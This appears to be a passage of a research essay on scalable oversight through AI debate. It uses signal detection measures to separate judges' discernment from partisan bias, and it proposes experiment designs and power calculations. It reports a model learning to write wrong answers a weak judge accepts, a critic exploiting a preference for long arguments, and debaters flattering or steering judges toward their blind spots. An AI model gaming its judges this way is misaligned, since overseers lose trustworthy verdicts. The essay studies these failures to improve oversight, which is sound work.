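| After consultancy | 58% | 66% | −0.14 | 0.43 |

Debate raised discernment by 0.42, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Bias fell by 0.20, with a similar margin, so chance could just barely explain the drop. Before the debate, the judges could not tell true statements from false ones, and someone with no discernment does not become more accurate by becoming less biased. The rise in overall accuracy, from 48% to 59%, therefore came from better discernment. After consultancy, neither measure had changed much, but judges' average confidence had risen from 57 to 73.

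The bias before the debate was almost the same as the 0.66 in the 80-headline political study, although these topics were not partisan. Much of this bias was reasonable. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed should doubt that the United States banned them from carrying passengers.

The two groups consisted of different people. If those with the true general belief also knew more about the details, some of the apparent bias reflects their greater knowledge. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them.

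Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. If they had learned only one fact from the debate, their general belief should have biased their answers to the new question just as much. By the same formula, their bias was 0.78 before the debate and 0.42 after it. The debate may have weakened the general belief itself, but there were too few judges to be confident, and the questions before and after were not the same.

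Combining judges' answers did not remove a bias that most of the judges shared. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of judges who had read the same debate into panels of three and took a majority vote. Panels in which most members had begun with the true general belief chose the true statement 83% of the time. Panels in which most had begun with the false one chose it 42% of the time, up from 19% before the debate. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy further.

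The debaters in both of these experiments did not know what their human judges believed. The experiments therefore tested whether debate helps people who have opinions, but not what happens when a debater tailors its arguments to those opinions.

### AI judges with assigned opinions

AI judges are cheaper than people, and researchers can assign them any opinion. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges and told it to judge as that person. After debates, these persona judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters did not know the persona and 78.5% when they did, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

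Telling the debaters about the judge's beliefs evidently did no harm here. But both sides had the information, and nobody had trained them to win by exploiting it. Irving and Askell described the danger of debaters trained to do that.

It is also doubtful that the personas reproduced human bias. In debates, the persona judges gave the same answer as their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, but judges with these accuracy rates would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans more often (67.9%), although unrelated mistakes would have produced only about 58% agreement. The personas made the model more accurate without making its mistakes more like those of the people it was imitating. Their accuracy may justify using such judges for supervision, but they are a poor substitute for people in a study of human bias.

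Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a true or false general belief in the instructions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy only from 51.5% to 52.5%, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when it had been given the true belief and fell from 17% to 6% when it had been given the false one. By the formulas above, its bias rose from about 1.5 to 2.9. Its discernment seems to have risen as well, from 0.1 to 0.7, though estimates are fragile when accuracy is this close to 100%.

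Claude Sonnet 4 also moved towards whichever belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% when it was given the false belief. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false belief may therefore be following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence of how AI judges treat beliefs they acquired in training.

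An opinionated judge can also influence which side an AI system chooses to argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four language models to choose a side on 145 moral and other contentious questions. Each model first read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's usual answer. The models tended to choose the judge's side, even though they were more persuasive when they argued for their usual answer. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure discernment. It does suggest that assigning sides matters, because debaters who choose freely might both argue for what the judge already believes.

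### When the prior opinion is about the AI system

Judges with no view on a question may still have one about the AI system that answers it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was correct most of the time, but not always. In this case, the congenial answer is whichever one the model gave.

In the first study, 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers.

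They overruled a wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. Together with their overall accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and up to 63% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.6. (Their real discernment was probably lower, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation.)

That threshold is lenient, but a judge who wanted only to be right should have been even more lenient. With this discernment and a model that is right 75% of the time, the c that maximizes accuracy is about −1.8. A judge using it would accept 98% of the right answers and 94% of the wrong ones. They would be right slightly more than 75% of the time but nearly useless as a supervisor, because they would catch only about one error in 16. The more reliable AI systems become, the more a judge who aims only for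 accuracy benefits from deferring in this way.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it, which amounts to a one-round debate. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73% compared with 69%). They may have become more discerning or just warier of the model. Their acceptance of right answers did not noticeably fall, which suggests better discernment, but a planned test found no sign that their shifts in opinion depended more than the others' on whether the model was right.

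In the second study, 106 people each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. After the research, their confidence in GPT-4's answer had risen less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But confidence in wrong answers still rose, even in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

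Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They think participants became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Alternatively, the questions themselves may have been misleading, so that anyone who researched them would have drifted towards the wrong answer. The best check would be to compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer. Only ten people researched them that way, and they were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen the answer.

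The researchers also warn that judges can be influenced by an AI system's answer without seeing it, if they can guess what it would be. Debate offers some protection as long as the judge doesn't know which side the system would choose for itself. But when the question is whether a powerful AI system is safe, the judge can easily guess that system's answer.

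## Which quantity should a debate experiment measure?

A debate experiment with opinionated judges should measure discernment and partisan acceptance bias separately, then calculate accuracy at the base rate the judges will meet in practice. The most important figure depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone who acts on a verdict wants few errors, while someone who uses verdicts to train debaters needs to know that a debater can't win by telling judges what they want to hear. A researcher who claims that debate favours the truth has to show that discernment improved.

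### What accuracy hides

Suppose a judge has a d′ of 0.8 and thresholds of −0.35 for congenial claims and +0.35 for uncongenial ones. Her bias is the difference between the thresholds, 0.70, which is ordinary for a headline study. The table shows how often she is right when half the claims on each side are true, and how two improvements would change that.

| | d′ | Bias | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
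| The judge as she is | 0.8 | 0.7 | 64.7% |
| With no bias | 0.8 | 0 | 65.5% |
| With better discernment | 1.2 | 0.7 | 71.4% |

Removing her bias entirely would improve her accuracy by less than one percentage point, about as much as raising her d′ by 0.05. In an experiment with 448 debates, the margin of error on accuracy is about 4 points, so a protocol that removed its judges' partisan bias would appear to have failed. As with Maya, removing the bias would mainly change which claims she gets wrong. She would accept 34% of congenial falsehoods and reject 34% of uncongenial truths, down from 48% of each.

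Accuracy also depends on what share of the claims are true. If 80% of the congenial claims are true, this judge gets 72% of them right. If only 20% are true, she gets 57% right, with the same discernment and threshold. That 15-point difference is larger than the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy that Rahman and colleagues found.

Researchers who score AI judges have faced the same problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used macro-F1 instead of accuracy because accuracy would reward a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. But *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that macro-F1 also changes with the base rate. For the judge above, macro-F1 is .62 when 80% of congenial claims are true and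 .54 when 20% are.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims judged true and the share of false claims judged false. Her balanced accuracy is 64.7% at any base rate. But balanced accuracy is the raw discernment score rescaled, so it still changes with her threshold.

A shift in threshold can look like a loss of ability. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an AI assistant's recommendations, which were presented with more or less detailed accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. The models caught nearly every error regardless of the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. With equal numbers of correct and faulty recommendations, its accuracy would have dropped from about 71% to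 52%, although it was still catching the errors.

Its d′ would have dropped too, because it already caught almost all the errors and that rate could hardly rise. Signal detection measures can separate discernment from the threshold only if the task is hard enough for both rates to change.

*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments of truths and lies, found that percentage correct and signal detection sensitivity (d′) were almost perfectly correlated. Percentage correct can therefore be a good substitute for d′ in some settings, but not for a measure of bias.

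### When someone will act on the verdict

Someone who will use a verdict only to decide how to act should care about how many errors the judge makes and how much harm each one does. A biased judge may still serve this person well. When 80% of congenial claims are true, the judge in the example does about 7 points better on them than an unbiased judge with the same discernment, because she is lenient toward claims that are mostly true, but she does about 8 points worse when only 20% are true.

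An experiment needn't use the real base rate to estimate accuracy at that rate. If p is the share of claims that are true in practice,

accuracy = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

This assumes that judges keep the same thresholds when the base rate changes. Judges who learn that most claims are false would probably become stricter, so a researcher should check the estimate with at least some judges who see a realistic mix of true and false claims.

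In an example from Collot and colleagues, the choice of measure changes which judge looks better. Two judges screen 1,000 answers from a language model, 83 of which break a safety rule. The first catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable answers. The second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, but the second makes fewer errors, 105 compared with 153.

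A judge who never flagged anything would make only 83 errors, so an error count alone can mean little when violations are rare. If missing a violation is worse than a false alarm, the researcher has to give misses more weight. By the usual formulas, the two judges have fairly similar d′ values, 1.74 and 1.58, and differ more in their thresholds.

A judge can also be accurate just by deferring to a reliable AI system. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

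Recchia and colleagues found signs of a similar strategy when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people had shorter conversations with the model before right answers than before wrong ones (4.5 turns compared with 5.6). They may have relied on their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model otherwise. That would raise accuracy without helping anyone catch a mistake outside their own knowledge. So an experiment should also report how accurate the judges would have been if they had always accepted the AI system's answer.

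### When the verdict trains the debaters

Training turns each verdict into a reward, so it matters which arguments win. Two protocols can have the same accuracy even though they would train debaters to do very different things. In the table, half the claims are true and each judge's two thresholds are symmetric around zero. The truth about a claim is welcome if the claim is congenial and true or uncongenial and false, and unwelcome otherwise.

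| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Partisan acceptance bias | 0 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Honest debater wins with a welcome truth | 69% | 92% |
| Honest debater wins with an unwelcome truth | 69% | 46% |

Protocol B has the better discernment and the same accuracy. But 54% of the time, its judges prefer a falsehood that suits them to a truth that doesn't. If debaters could tell what a judge wanted to hear, B would reward them for arguing it, even when it was false.

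Under these assumptions, the honest debater wins more than half of the debates about unwelcome truths only if d′ is larger than the bias. In the 80-headline political study, d′ was smaller, averaging 0.52 against a bias of 0.66. It was also smaller for judges who had read a debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where the earlier estimates were 0.27 for d′ and 0.48 for the bias. Those judges chose the congenial statement 56% of the time when it was false.

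Improvements that matter little for accuracy can therefore matter a lot for training. The judge at the start of this section picks the honest debater in 52% of debates about unwelcome truths. Raising her d′ to 1.2 would increase that to 60%, and removing her bias would increase it to 66%, even though raising her d′ would improve her accuracy more.

The danger depends on who the judges are. If they are split evenly between the two political camps, and the debaters can't tell which camp a judge belongs to, an argument that pleases judges in one camp will displease judges in the other. The honest debater would then win 69% of the time on every claim under protocol B, as under A, and accuracy would be an adequate measure. The incentive to flatter returns when most judges share a belief, or when debaters can work out who is judging. This reasoning comes from the signal detection model, and no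 experiment has tested it by training debaters on the verdicts of opinionated people.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for training. They propose the agent score difference, which is the reward an AI system would get for arguing for the true answer minus the reward it would get for arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of .8 when the system argues for it, and the false answer .6 when the system argues for that, the difference is ln(.8) − ln(.6), or 0.29. They note that if judges simply report their own opinion and reward systems for matching it, a system does best by arguing for whatever the judge already believes.

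This measures the right thing, but an average over all claims can still hide the problem. If judges' stated probabilities matched the win rates in the table, the average difference would be 0.81 for protocol A and 1.14 for protocol B. B scores higher because its large reward for welcome truths outweighs its penalty for unwelcome ones. Under the quadratic version that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer in practice, the two protocols would score about the same. Researchers who use this measure should report it separately for welcome and unwelcome truths.

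Accepting a wrong answer may also do more harm than rejecting a right one. In the format Elasky and colleagues studied, one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. A wrongful acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning in the proposer, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. In three of their five model pairings, adding a critic cut wrongful acceptances by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed wrongful rejections. In signal detection terms, those judges became more discerning and somewhat stricter.

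The judge needs to be measured during training as well as before it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

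The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. A critic could exploit congeniality in a similar way, but a word limit would not prevent it. People show comparable weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave rhetorical tricks to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, and verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

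Trained debaters may also steer a debate towards the questions on which a judge is most likely to err. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes how this could defeat a judge who makes few mistakes on ordinary questions. A judge whose average bias is modest could still be very biased on a few topics, and debaters could keep returning to those topics. So experiments need to measure the bias separately for each topic, and measure it again as training proceeds.

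### When the claim is that debate favours the truth

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, hearing both sides should raise d′ by making true claims seem more plausible relative to false ones. A rise in accuracy is weaker evidence, because it could come from a change in thresholds that happened to suit the claims being tested.

The area under the ROC curve is the better measure if judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, particularly because true and false claims may vary in plausibility by different amounts. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied how well language models recognise AI-written text, calculated d′ from this area, so its results did not depend on having equal numbers of AI and human texts.

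Researchers in that study also reversed the order of the two possible answers and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Both changes should move only the threshold. Debate researchers could run the same check by telling judges different base rates. If d′ changed noticeably, the signal detection model behind these measures would not fit the judges well.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a forum essay, proposes measuring d′ within a single debate. Judges would choose a winner and also rate each smaller claim the debaters make, and researchers would check whether judges are more confident in their right ratings than in their wrong ones. The author found no earlier use of these measures in debate research, and nobody has tested the proposal. It would yield many ratings from each debate, but someone would have to establish whether each smaller claim is true. A judge might also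 spot most of the false claims and still pick the wrong winner.

A higher d′ doesn't show that the contest between debaters caused the improvement. Debaters introduce facts, and a judge who read the same facts in a neutral summary might do equally well. To credit the adversarial format, a researcher needs a comparison group of judges who see the same evidence without the arguments.

### What confidence and first answers add

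Judges' confidence matters when an overseer has to decide which verdicts to rely on and which to send to an expert. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, so an overseer who used it would need another way to settle nearly three-quarters of the questions.

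The natural measure for a debate experiment is a proper score, such as the Brier score, which gives judges their best expected result when they report the probability they really believe. The Brier score rewards both discernment and realistic confidence, so it summarizes overall performance well but is poor at showing which of the two explains a good or bad result.

Rahman and colleagues' judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate. They had been right 63.2% of the time beforehand, and if they had simply reported 63% confidence in every answer, they would already have scored 0.233. A protocol could therefore match nearly all of that gain just by making judges less sure of themselves. (Their accuracy did rise as well, so modesty can't be the whole explanation.)

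Comparing each judge's final answer with their first makes an experiment more sensitive, because it removes much of the variation in what judges already knew. Recchia and colleagues planned in advance to measure the change in the log-odds that a judge gave the correct answer. Going from 60% to 80% on the correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.98.

But judges can move towards the truth on average for many reasons. They may defer to an AI system that is usually right, or abandon a mistaken party line without learning to weigh evidence any better. The change from the first answer is most useful for estimating changes in d′ and bias more precisely, not as a replacement for them.

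### A design that measures both

In 2025, Carro and colleagues called for experiments that measure judges' prior beliefs and test whether debate reduces their influence. The following design would do that for political claims. It combines established methods but has not been tried in this form.

Some weeks before the experiment, a survey identifies equal numbers of judges from two political camps. The researchers then choose true and false claims that favour each camp, matched as closely as possible for plausibility. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng recommend crossing truth and congeniality in this way for studies of misinformation. Both camps judge every claim, so the comparison between congenial and uncongenial claims uses the same claims on both sides. A pilot study should remove claims that almost everyone gets right.

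The researchers randomly assign judges to debate, consultancy or no help. Every judge gives a probability that the claim is true, spends a fixed time on the claim, and then gives a probability again. Judges may not answer exactly 50%, so each answer also counts as "true" or "false". Debaters and consultants argue for assigned sides, and each consultant argues for the correct side on half of the congenial claims and half of the uncongenial ones.

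Judges in the no-help group just think about the claim again. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. instead used judges' first answers as the baseline, which shows what judges knew but not how they would have answered after a second look. Time to think improved discernment slightly in one headline experiment, so part of a debate's apparent effect might come from the extra time to think.

The analysis extends the probit regression described earlier. Truth and congeniality are again coded +½ and −½, and "debate" is 1 for judges who saw a debate and 0 for those who had no help:

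z(probability of answering "true") = b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × congeniality + b₃ × truth × congeniality + debate × (g₀ + g₁ × truth + g₂ × congeniality + g₃ × truth × congeniality)

The b coefficients describe judges without help, and the g coefficients give the difference debate makes. The example assumes debate raises d′ from 0.8 to 1.2 and lowers the bias from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Coefficient | Effect of debate | Example |
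|---|---|---|
| g₀ | Change in readiness to call any claim true | 0 |
| g₁ | Change in d′ | 0.4 |
| g₂ | Change in partisan acceptance bias | −0.2 |
| g₃ | Change in the d′ gap between congenial and uncongenial claims | 0 |

Consultancy has its own g coefficients. To also use the first answers, the researchers add a before-or-after term that interacts with every other term. The effect of debate is then how much more judges changed with a debate than without help. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information* uses a simpler model of the same family to separate people's general readiness to expect antibiotics from their ability to tell when a patient needs them.

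The model needs terms for individual judges and claims, as in the headline studies, but small experiments may not have enough data to estimate all of them. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a perception study, used a separate intercept for each participant in every model, but added other individual effects only if the software could estimate them without warnings. Simplifying the model is sometimes unavoidable, but leaving out differences between judges would make the results look more certain than they are.

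### Interpreting the four outcomes

The two main results, g₁ and g₂, allow four broad outcomes.

| | Bias falls | Bias doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment rises | Judges use the arguments and favour their own side less | Judges use the arguments but still favour their own side |
| Discernment doesn't rise | Judges are more even-handed but no better at telling true from false | Debate has improved neither |

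If discernment rises and bias stays the same, debate favours the truth in the sense its supporters intend. Accuracy will rise noticeably, and honest debaters will win more often, even when the truth is unwelcome. But a debater trained on these verdicts may still gain by telling judges what they want to hear if the bias is still larger than d′.

If only the bias falls, accuracy will hardly change when half the claims are true, but the two camps would agree more and flattery would be less effective. The lower bias would not help on questions where judges have no side, just as Paul's improvement in the first example would not.

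Debate can improve judges' discernment and reduce their bias without making them more fair-minded. As explained earlier, the best bias for someone with a given prior belief is inversely proportional to d′. A judge whose d′ rose from 0.8 to 1.2 with the same prior belief should reduce a bias of 0.70 to about 0.47 just by taking account of the better evidence. Only a larger fall would suggest that debate had weakened the belief or the wish to see it confirmed. This benchmark assumes that judges set their thresholds well, which no debate experiment has checked.

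If neither improves, accuracy may still have changed because judges became more or less willing to call any claim true, which the coefficient g₀ would show. Researchers also have to distinguish no improvement from too little data to detect one, and a lack of data is a serious problem here.

### How many debates it takes

The standard error of d′ depends on the two rates and the numbers of true and false claims judged, n_T and n_F:

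standard error of d′ = √[ H(1 − H) / (n_T × h_H²) + FA(1 − FA) / (n_F × h_FA²) ]

Here h_H and h_FA are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(FA). Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions for each protocol. If half of those sessions involved true claims and half involved false ones, a hit rate of .70 and a false-alarm rate of .30 would make both heights 0.348 and the standard error of d′ about 0.12. The estimated d′ of 1.05 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 1.29.

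That does not yet account for the same people judging many claims. If 51 judges supplied the sessions and their true d′ values had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.14.

Comparing two protocols is harder because both estimates are uncertain. Even without the allowance for repeated judges, two groups of 448 sessions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ only if the difference were at least about 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take roughly 2,700 sessions per protocol, or about 500 hours of judging at 11 minutes a session, the average in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

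The bias has about the same standard error as d′ if half the claims are congenial and half are uncongenial. The difference in d′ between congenial and uncongenial claims has twice that standard error, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many sessions. An experiment large enough to detect an overall improvement in discernment might therefore be too small to show whether debate helps less with congenial claims.

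A study large enough to test accuracy can be too small to estimate these measures precisely. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief, and they recruited 507. With the minimum of 40 judges per protocol, each judging one debate, the standard error of d′ would have been about 0.28.

Simulation is the best way to plan the full regression, because no simple formula covers all its terms. Researchers invent judges and claims with plausible differences, generate answers, and count how often the analysis detects an effect of the size they care about. Recchia and colleagues simulated a simpler comparison and estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions.

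Careful design can also reduce the amount of data needed. Using the same claims under every protocol keeps differences in claim difficulty from distorting the comparison. If judges read the debates without questioning the debaters, people from both camps can read the same transcript. Researchers can then attribute any difference between the camps' verdicts to the judges rather than to one camp having heard a more skilful debater.
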